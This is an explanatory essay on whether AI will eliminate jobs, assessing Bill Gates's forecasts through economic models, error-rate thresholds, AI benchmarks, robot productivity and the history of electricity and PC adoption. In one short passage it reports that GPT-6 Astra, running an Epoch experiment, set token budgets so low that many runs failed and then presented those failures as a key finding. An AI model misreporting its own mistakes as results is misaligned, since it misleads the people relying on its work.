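|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $70 | 2 times as many | 1.9 |
| 90% | $46 | 10 times as many | 3.0 |
| 99% | $40.60 | 100 times as many | 5.1 |
| 100% | $40 | no number is enough | none is enough |

In the last row, the firm could win every client in the world without hiring anyone, because AI does the extra work too. The Jevons paradox would still hold, and people would buy far more bookkeeping, but none of it would be done by humans.

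Gates relies on the same distinction when he concedes that new demand will soften job losses in software engineering "as long as some tasks, such as design, are better done by humans". Given that condition, he and Bessen more or less agree, but they differ over how long it will hold, which depends on how quickly AI learns to work without supervision.

The optimists have a better reply than high elasticity: money saved on one kind of work creates demand for other work, even if demand for the first hardly grows. A café that saves $60 a month on bookkeeping can spend it on window cleaning, for example. This is the most persuasive form of the lump-of-labour point, and it explains how whole economies coped when demand for cloth or food stopped growing. It fails only if machines also do the other work that people spend the saved money on.

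### The $20 worker and the $10 robot

Even then, many economists would say, people would still have work to do. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each does best by focusing on what it is relatively good at, its comparative advantage. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

Gates mentions a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. Suppose she cleans hotel rooms, and the robot cleans as fast as she does but packs boxes three times as fast as a person. If robots are scarce, warehouses will pay up to $60 an hour for one, because it does the work of three packers at $20 each. No hotel will pay that much for work she does for $20, so she keeps her job. Her comparative advantage in cleaning protects her even though the robot is at least as good at both tasks.

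Now suppose manufacturers can supply as many robots as anyone wants at $10 an hour. Once the warehouses have enough, hotels can rent them at $10 too. The worker is still relatively better at cleaning than at packing, so cleaning is still her best option. But no hotel will pay her more than the $10 it would pay for a robot to do the same work. If the cost of a robot falls to $2 an hour, her wage can be no more than $2. Gates expects robots to become dramatically cheaper.

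Comparative advantage therefore shows that people can always do something useful, but not that anyone will pay them enough to live on. It protects workers only while machines are scarce, which for AI mostly means while computing power is scarce.

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its central place in production, much as horses had lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived. Horses had a comparative advantage too. Long after tractors had taken over ploughing, dairies used horses to deliver milk door to door. But a horse had to earn more than its hay and stabling cost, and as engines improved, fewer and fewer did, so owners stopped breeding them.

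Unlike horses, people can own the machines, directly or through a pension, and can vote for taxes and rules that give them a share of what machines produce. But neither raises the market value of an hour of their work, so Leontief's comparison is much better as a warning about wages than as a prediction of how people will live.

### Economies in which AI can do everything

In two recent models, economists work out what happens to pay when AI can do every task that people do. Korinek and Suh assume that AI automates simple tasks before complex ones. In their model, automation raises wages at first, because people concentrate on the tasks machines cannot do, and the machines' abundant output makes those tasks more valuable. But as fewer of these tasks remain, people crowd into them until there is no longer enough useful work for everyone. Some people then have to do work that machines can do,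 for what the machines would cost, and everyone's wage falls to that level.

In their model labour stays scarce as long as

share of tasks automated < K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital (machines, including computers) and L the amount of labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, the limit is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In their numerical example, wages climb ever faster until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks. From around 83 per cent they fall by about 85 per cent.

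George treats two centuries of automation and rising pay as evidence that the next wave will also raise pay. But in Korinek and Suh's model, pay also rises before the limit, so rising pay gives workers no warning of the fall. History therefore cannot show whether the limit is near or does not exist.

Investment can delay or reverse the fall, because automation makes capital more profitable, people build more of it, and more capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

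- In the "business-as-usual" version, there is no upper limit to how complex human tasks can be. AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finishes. Wages rise indefinitely, at about the pace of the past century.
- In the "baseline AGI" version, AI can do everything within 20 years. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- In the "aggressive AGI" version, the same happens within five years. Growth is about ten times as fast as under business as usual.
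- In the "bout of automation" version, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks, such as office work, and then slows down. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up.

Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall if automation moves too fast, even if AI never learns to do everything. So Gates could be right about the damage but wrong that AI can replace all human thinking. In that case, he would also be wrong that the damage is permanent.

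Korinek and Suh also allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society keeps for people even though machines could do them. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. Gates's "Human Reserved" category is the same idea.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a result that sounds different. He also assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power, or compute, keeps growing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to his paper, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms, as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, which might include producing energy, delivering goods or advancing science. Supplementary work is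 work that people value but growth does not depend on, such as crafts, hospitality or live performance.

Restrepo finds that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because an economy that left any of it entirely to a fixed number of people would stop growing. Machines may never take over some supplementary work, since compute has better uses. Fortune (2026) presented this as an argument that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough to replace. Restrepo is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" and saying it concerns much of today's work.

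Keeping the work does not mean keeping up with the economy. In Restrepo's model the most a worker can earn is

wage ≤ A × C

where A is what a unit of compute adds to output and C is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding thing she can do. If it takes 50 units of compute to match an hour of a plumber's hardest work, and each unit is worth 40 cents, the plumber cannot earn more than $20 an hour. This limit does not rise as the economy grows. If H is the compute it would take to replicate the whole workforce and Q is the compute the economy actually has, workers' share of income is at most H / (Q + H). When Q equals H, that is a half. When Q is 99 times as large, it is 1 per cent.

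That end point may be much further off than the next decade. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. This is only a rough guide to the timing, since software can do a bookkeeper's job without imitating a whole brain.

Restrepo also finds that workers' total pay would be higher than before AGI. He reasons that a small, representative group of workers could set up a town without AGI and produce as much as they used to, so a competitive economy cannot pay such a group less. But the town would need land and energy, and AI companies may outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks that AGI would also expand the supply of such resources. Korinek and Suh, by contrast, find that fixed resources can make the fall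 in wages worse. Restrepo's result also concerns total pay, so some workers could lose heavily while others gain.

Restrepo finds that wages rise and Korinek and Suh find that they collapse because they measure from different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do no work. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, full automation returns the wage to its level with no automation, so the collapse erases what machines had added to pay. Today's workers already enjoy some of those gains, so Korinek and Suh's comparison is more relevant to them.

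In both models, everyone who wants a job finds one at whatever wage employers will pay. The models are therefore about pay, whereas Gates's headline claim is about the number of jobs. Low pay would lead to "far fewer" jobs if something, such as a legal minimum wage, stopped wages from falling far enough to keep everyone employed, or if people chose to live on benefits, savings or a partner's income rather than work for $2 an hour. Minimum wages and people who would make that choice both exist, so the step from low pay to fewer jobs is plausible, but it means that policy and personal choice will help determine how many jobs there are. In the full text, Gates also predicts that there will be fewer good jobs and that a small group will take most of the gains unless someone intervenes. The models support these predictions more directly than they support his forecast about the total number of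 jobs.

### Whether one industry could take in another's workers

Gates considers mass job losses inevitable if nobody acts, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, because displaced workers will have almost no other jobs to move into. Whether they can find other jobs depends on whether there is work that machines cannot do as cheaply as people, and whether customers will pay for more of it.

The claim is strong within office work. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators in the 1920s could learn to type. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI in the 2020s could retrain as a paralegal or a loan assessor, but Gates lists both jobs among those AI will take over. Much the same software can do all three.

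The claim is weaker for physical and personal work, at least for now. Gates himself says robots lag behind AI. In the meantime, AI is creating some of this work. a16z points out that building data centres has caused a surge in demand for skilled tradespeople, which it expects to last at least until 2030.

About 18 million Americans work in office and administrative support. If AI eliminated a third of those jobs over ten years, about 600,000 people a year would need other work. The health care and social assistance sector added more jobs than that in 2024, but it was already growing to care for an ageing population, and most of its new jobs went to people who needed work anyway. To take in the office workers as well, the sector would have to grow nearly twice as fast, and patients, insurers or taxpayers would have to pay for that growth.

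An economist writing in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) argues that jobs are safer from AI in services people buy locally than in industries that export. A company that sells abroad has to match its foreign rivals' costs, so it must use AI if they do, and he considers job losses in such industries unstoppable. Local services do not face this pressure. He expects strong demand there for specifically human work, since "we will not want to be cared for only by robots", and thinks people will more probably want humans working with robots. But local businesses still compete with each other, so these jobs depend on customers who prefer a person and will pay extra for one.

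AI's breadth could also help displaced workers. If AI makes many things cheaper at once, everyone who still has an income can spend more on whatever machines do not provide. George expects even extreme inequality to create jobs, because the newly rich will spend their money on services. That is possible, but demand for carers, cooks and personal trainers would then depend on the tastes of fairly few people, and large numbers of former office workers would compete to serve them. Korinek and Suh find something similar when they give the workers in their model different skills. A shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, and most people's labour loses much of its value.

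Taken literally, the no-refuge claim is too strong, and Gates does not hold to it consistently. He writes in the full essay that many people will move to other jobs, though with considerable upheaval. He is more convincing about individual workers. He writes that a 55-year-old builder who loses his job to a robot cannot simply go to work in an elder care home and expect to find it fulfilling. The care home may well have a vacancy, but it will probably pay less than the building site did, and less still if thousands of others apply.

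## How close AI is to working without supervision

How soon office workers start competing for such vacancies depends a good deal on how long companies need people to check AI's work. Gates says the turning point will come when AI makes almost no errors. He does not say how few that is, and the number varies enormously by task.

### When checking stops paying

Suppose the phone assistant at the dental practice books 1,000 appointments a month. The receptionist can check a booking in a minute, which costs 40 cents of her time, and she catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. A mistake that gets through leaves a dentist idle and costs $80. Checking is worth the money as long as

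cost of a check < error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

Checking all of the assistant's bookings costs $400. If it gets 2 per cent of them wrong, checking saves $1,280, but at 0.5 per cent it saves only $320, so the practice stops checking. The break-even point is one mistake in 160 bookings. Once the error rate falls below that, the software goes from assisting the receptionist to replacing her at this task, even though a few patients a month still turn up at the wrong time.

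Suppose the software also records allergies, and a mistake there costs $8,000 on average. If a check still costs 50 cents, the practice should keep checking until errors fall to one in 16,000. To be 95 per cent sure that errors are that rare, someone has to check about 48,000 records without finding a mistake, and may have to start again when the supplier switches to a new model.

Companies will therefore cross Gates's threshold one task at a time, starting where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. The research group Epoch AI has partly crossed it for making basic charts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 can produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, and that Epoch now partly automates this step. That success rate would be far too low for allergy records, but a bad chart is usually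 easy to notice and quick to redo.

Many jobs could disappear before AI can work without supervision. If an accountant can check in six minutes what used to take an hour to prepare, one person can oversee as much work as ten used to do, and the other nine jobs would depend on clients wanting far more accounting. Removing supervision matters more where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, as when a lawyer reads a long contract for missing clauses. In some occupations, the law also requires a qualified person to sign the work, however few errors AI makes.

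### How small errors add up

A bookkeeper closing a month's accounts might go through 100 steps, from downloading bank statements to matching each payment with an invoice. If one wrong step spoils the result, software that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job correctly only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
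|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People make mistakes at every stage too, and they get through long jobs by noticing and correcting them. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing the 100-step job rises from 37 to 90 per cent. So Gates has good reason to stress models that check their own work.

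The calculation assumes that a model's errors are independent of each other and of its ability to notice them. But a model that misunderstands the task at the start may repeat the misunderstanding in every later step, including its checks, which will then pass. When Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

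### Tests on real work

That experiment was part of Epoch's attempt to find out whether AI could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the requirements it would set for an employee, so 100 per cent would mean it could safely hand over the task. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions every time.

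In November, Epoch published a second round of results, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six recent models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 82 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one organisation and are more demanding than much office work, but few other tests apply the standard an employer would.

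The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a broader sample of work, 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and measures the share it completes to a standard a client would accept. In the first results, in 2025, the best system completed 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, double the next best model's score, according to the newsletter Signals' *Issue #72* (2026). This is fast progress from a low base, but a client would still have rejected about five in six of the projects.

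Other tests of professional work give very different scores. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5 per cent. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also test finance and law in *GDPx*, along with chip design, biology and other fields where they expect AI to earn the most. The best model they tested scored 12 per cent. The difference probably reflects how hard the chosen tasks are more than anything about law or finance. Both scores are useful for comparing models, but neither gives a company the error rate it needs to decide whether to stop checking the AI's work.

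In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model's share of wins and ties rose from just under half in September 2025 to about 71 per cent in December. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are so uneven. GDPval has a more basic limit as a measure of unsupervised work, because a model can match or beat the expert in seven comparisons out of ten and still produce something disastrous in one of the other three.

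Consistency has to be tested separately from average accuracy. Suppose an AI system answers 100 kinds of customer question. It always gets 80 kinds right, and it gets the other 20 right 85 per cent of the time. A company that tries each kind once would see about 97 correct answers, although the system is dependable on only 80 kinds. Customers would soon run into errors on the other 20, because they ask the same questions repeatedly in slightly different words.

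### How long AI can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put it at about five hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, in February 2026. The second figure was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for the model.

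In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and that METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. Cotra describes a slower long-run pace of a little less than two doublings a year between 2019 and 2025.

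Half the time is nowhere near good enough for unsupervised work. A commenter on *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, put the requirement at between 95 and 99.9 per cent, depending on the field. A simple model shows how far apart these standards are. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, then

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

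where t is the length of the task and h the model's horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon would finish a ten-minute task 99 per cent of the time. To finish an eight-hour task that reliably, it would need a horizon of about 550 hours.

Getting from 12 hours to 550 takes five and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months from February 2026, it would reach 550 hours at about the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would get there in spring 2029. Both dates fall well within the decade Gates gives for AI to spread. This calculation is only a rough guide. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's approach using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Splitting a half-hour job into ten-minute pieces may therefore improve reliability less than the formula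 implies.

A bigger problem is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), METR's chart covers only programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI could displace. Even within AI research, AI does worse on real work than extrapolations of the chart suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared such extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

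A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improves at real work as fast as it does on METR's chart, the gap delays unsupervised AI by 20 months at the faster pace and by about three years at the slower one. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Five months of data from one company are too little to confirm this, but if the pattern continues, forecasts based on METR's chart will be much too early for ordinary jobs.

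### Whether models can fix their own reliability

Gates says that reliability is improving quickly as researchers create models that can "check their own work and improve themselves". The claim is strongest for tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right. For these tasks, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

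An automatic check also helps after training. Suppose a model writes working code half of the time and a program can reliably test it. The model can simply try again until the code passes. If its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 99.9%

Without such a test, the company can't tell which five of the ten attempts to throw away. A reliable test is therefore the most important condition for giving AI a month-long task, according to a blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study in which METR introduced its chart. The reviewer expects AI to complete such tasks half of the time within five years if a test exists, but notes that correctness is often ambiguous in real software work, which has no referee. METR found that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes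 that passed an automatic test.

Most of the jobs Gates expects AI to affect contain some work that a program can check and some that it cannot.

| Work | What a program can check | What needs judgement or time |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether it does what the client needed |
| Loan assessment | Whether the stated income matches the payslips | Whether the borrower repays, which takes years to learn |
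| Data analysis | Whether the totals add up | Whether the result matters or comes from a faulty set-up |
| Customer support | Whether the refund matches the order | Whether this customer deserves an exception |
| Patient triage | Whether the decision follows the written rules | Whether the patient left out an important symptom |

Omissions are especially hard to catch. In one of the 50 realistic tax cases in Surge AI's test *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It did not tell her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. A good accountant would have mentioned that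 deadline, but a program that checked only the answer to her question would still have marked the response correct.

Models are weaker at judging work that is hard to check, including their own. In Epoch's November test, they preferred their own output to better work by people. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, however. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends in work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish, so the prediction of "soon" is a guess.

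Gates's other point, that models improve themselves, has better support now than when he wrote the essay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully assess this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

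METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where developers can measure an improvement and train for it. Faster research may also improve judgement, but the estimate is not evidence that it will. On this evidence, Gates is probably right that reliability will soon stop being the main obstacle in much of coding and routine record-keeping. For loan decisions, tax advice and triage, he is predicting an advance that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

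### Robots

Gates expects robots to take longer. "Other than robots, I'd say the bad stuff is imminent," he told Axios. For 2030, he forecasts only that robots will begin to compete with people on some physical tasks. He thinks many Americans underestimate dexterous robots because much of the advanced work happens in other countries, "primarily China", or because they have seen viral videos of robots dancing badly.

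China installed 295,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world put together, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most industrial robots repeat a narrow set of movements in a space that engineers have arranged around them, which is very different from tidying a hotel room. Humanoid robots are meant for more varied work, and their hardware has become cheap. The Chinese company Unitree advertised a small one for $5,900 in July 2025. But early in 2026 UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, told the Financial Times that its factory humanoid was only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

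Gates's comparison of a $20-an-hour worker with a $10-an-hour robot depends on how fast the robot works. If it works half as fast as she does, it costs $20 to do what she does in an hour, the same as her wage. At 30 per cent of her speed, it costs $33. The robot can make up some of the difference by working at night, but a hotel needs most of its rooms cleaned between checkout and check-in.

A robot's errors are also harder to undo. A coding model can fail nine times on a copy of the program and deliver the tenth attempt, but a glass that a robot drops stays broken. If cleaning a room took 200 separate movements and the robot got 99.9 per cent of them right, it would finish 82 per cent of rooms without help. Cleaning 15 rooms a day, it would get stuck in about three. If each rescue took a person five minutes, one attendant could still look after many robots. The cost of rescues and breakages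 therefore matters more to a hotel than whether the robot is almost free of errors.

Rooms also differ, and the robot has to recognise the objects in them. A crumpled receipt on the desk may be rubbish, or the guest may need it for an expenses claim. Software that handles receipts perfectly in an accounts department doesn't need to find them under wet towels, so progress in office work may not carry over to a cluttered bathroom or a half-finished house.

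Gates's forecast for 2030 is modest enough that it will very probably come true. In a sense it already has, since wheeled robots deliver towels and takeaway meals to guests in many Chinese hotels. However, a robot that can deliver towels but can't make the bed takes over only one of a hotel worker's tasks.

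## How fast AI spreads compared with electricity and the personal computer

Gates's ten-year forecast depends on how long organizations take to change the way they work after buying AI. A hotel, for example, can buy a towel robot in a week and go on cleaning its rooms the old way for years. Gates says the personal computer took twenty years to change work, and he has since repeated that AI will not follow that pattern. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the Congress that begins in January 2027, he calls the analogy with the PC and the internet "totally misleading", rejecting the argument that AI will likewise be "neither radical nor rapid".

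### The delays AI avoids

Economists have two main explanations for why useful technologies spread slowly. One is that people copy each other, so a technology gains few users at first and many more once people have seen it work. The other is that people know about a technology but wait to buy it until it pays. In the early 1850s, a mechanical reaper was worth buying in the American Midwest only on farms with more than about 46 acres of grain. As the cost of labour rose relative to the cost of reapers, the threshold fell to about 35 acres, and many more farmers bought one. The economic historian Paul David worked this out in the 1960s.

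Gates's reasons mostly fit the second explanation, because each removes some of the cost or trouble that delayed the PC.

Gates's first reason is that AI runs on devices people already own. In 1981 IBM's first PC cost $1,565 without a screen or disk drive, which is more than $5,000 in today's money, so an office had to spend heavily before it knew whether the machines were useful. AI removes most of the delay this caused. Bryson (2026), a professor of ethics and technology, disagrees with much of Gates's essay in her blog post *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*, but calls this a good point. Companies still have to pay for the AI they use and connect it to their other systems. For example, a dental practice can try a phone assistant the same day, but the assistant can't book appointments until the supplier of the appointment software gives it access.

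People can use AI in ordinary language, so they don't have to memorise commands and spend less time learning. But they still have to find out what AI is good for and when to distrust it, which seems to take a while. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers about the tasks they use generative AI for (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). According to a St. Louis Fed summary, workers who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people doing similar work. Keen users probably start earlier, which would explain part of the difference. But age, education and sex explained little of it, and the researchers think learning to use AI takes effort.

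Gates also argues that AI can learn from existing data and the videos companies use to train staff. This cuts the time developers spend writing software, since they no longer have to code every rule of a job. But a training video for dental receptionists won't cover the rules of a particular office, such as one dentist's refusal to do root canals after four o'clock. Some of the most useful material is also confidential. A common measure of AI exposure, which estimates how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, predicts that 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do. Bick and his colleagues found similarly low use in other occupations that handle sensitive records.

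The last reason, that AI adapts to its users, is meant to address the delay businesses faced in fitting the PC into their procedures. Bryson objects that it sounds "as if bad AI is users' fault". A more serious problem is that businesses have no reason to change their procedures if a tool already fits them, and in the past the largest gains came from changing procedures.

### How factories changed for the electric motor

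David made this point about electricity in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, and did not supply half until about 1920.

A typical factory of the 1880s had one steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed machines into buildings several storeys high and put the machines that used the most power closest to the engine. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor used a large one to turn the same shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

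The big gains came when each machine had its own small electric motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, build cheaper single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to pull down a factory that still worked, so the new layout arrived mostly with new factories. Engineers also needed years of practice to design them well. By 1930, according to a16z, electricity supplied almost 80 per cent of manufacturing power. David linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

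A dental practice whose AI phone assistant takes calls exactly as the receptionist did is like a factory that used one large electric motor to turn its old shaft. The practice can install the assistant quickly because nothing else has to change, but for the same reason it saves little beyond the receptionist's time on the phone. Three practices would save more by sharing one front desk, but the dentists would have to agree on software, opening hours and who deals with patients who go to the wrong address.

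Offices should still reorganise faster than factories did, because they don't have to wait for a building to wear out. So only part of David's explanation applies to AI. People still need time to discover a better way of working, though AI could help them look for it.

### The PC and other technologies

Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1987, wrote that year, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had been growing by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973. Growth sped up only around 1995, 14 years after IBM launched its PC, and was nearly 3 per cent a year for the next decade. Gates's figure of twenty years is therefore about right, if a little long.

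Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt examined this delay in *Computing Productivity*, a 2003 study of 527 large American firms. Over one year, computers added about as much to a firm's output as they cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution to productivity growth was up to five times as large. The economists attributed the difference to the training and reorganisation that firms carried out over those years.

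*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a 2010 paper by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries over nearly two centuries. The average lag after invention was 45 years, but newer technologies arrived much sooner. The lag was around half a century for electricity, under 20 years for the PC and under ten for the internet. Given this trend, economists would have expected AI to arrive faster than any earlier technology, so its speed continues an old pattern, whereas Gates describes it as a break with the past.

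Comin and Hobijn's lag measures how long countries take to adopt a technology, but gives little indication of how much people then use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later studied usage and found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used new technologies had widened.

### How many people use AI, and how much

AI has spread faster than the PC did. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measured the adoption of each from its first mass-market product, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. After two years, nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. The internet had reached 20 per cent after two years and the PC after three.

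AI's early lead came mostly from use outside work. In 2024, NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* put workplace use at 28 per cent, similar to the PC at about the same stage. By August 2026, AI had moved ahead at work too, reaching about 44 per cent of workers in a little under four years, compared with about eleven for the PC, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

In their widely read 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that comparisons of adoption speed ignore price and how much people use the technology. Someone who asks a free chatbot for a birthday poem counts as a user, just like someone who bought a PC in 1984, even though the PC buyer had usually thought hard about the purchase and meant to use the machine.

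Hours of use give a better idea of depth. The table draws on the three economists' quarterly surveys, from the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The last column projects each measure forward on the usual S-curve, along which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year:

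users / non-users = k × e^(rt)

where k is the ratio at the start, r its growth rate and t the number of years. For work hours, the ratio rose from 4.1 / 95.9 to 6.3 / 93.7 in about 21 months, which is roughly 30 per cent a year.

| Generative AI in the US, ages 18–64 | Summer 2024 | Spring 2026 | Reaches 50% at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it at all | 44.6% | 61.8% | passed in 2025 |
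| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | early 2027 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | late 2027 |
| Work hours with help from AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 2036 |

The first three rows fit Gates's timetable easily. The last suggests that AI would help with half of all working hours only at the very end of his decade, and helping with work is much less than replacing it. The latest survey, from August 2026, doesn't suggest a faster pace. Overall use was 60.8 per cent and the share of hours was 5.3 per cent, both slightly lower than in spring, though a single quarter may be noise.

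Hours of use could also become a poor measure. A worker who spends five minutes giving instructions to an AI agent may report only five minutes of use, even if the agent then works alone all afternoon. Surveys of workers miss AI that operates without a worker. Only 7.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks say they use AI, but that figure excludes any who have lost their jobs to a phone assistant.

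Even shallow use of AI may already affect productivity. Workers reported that AI saved them 2.2 per cent of all working hours in spring 2026, up from 1.6 per cent in 2024. If they had turned all that time into extra output, it would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's launch, roughly half the speed-up after 1995. That is an upper estimate, because people are bad at judging how much time they save and may not spend all of it working.

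Bick and his colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of people performing a task who use AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3 per cent of tasks, and never exceeds 70 per cent. People with the same job often differ in their use of AI. AI could therefore spread much further without any technical advance.

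### How many businesses use it

Published figures for business use of AI vary enough to support conflicting arguments. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that used some kind of AI.

All three can be true. Firms with fewer than 50 staff make up 95 per cent of American firms but have only 27 per cent of the jobs, while firms with at least 250 make up under 1 per cent and have 56 per cent of the jobs. Large firms use AI more. A company with 10,000 employees also counts as an adopter even if only its marketing department uses AI.

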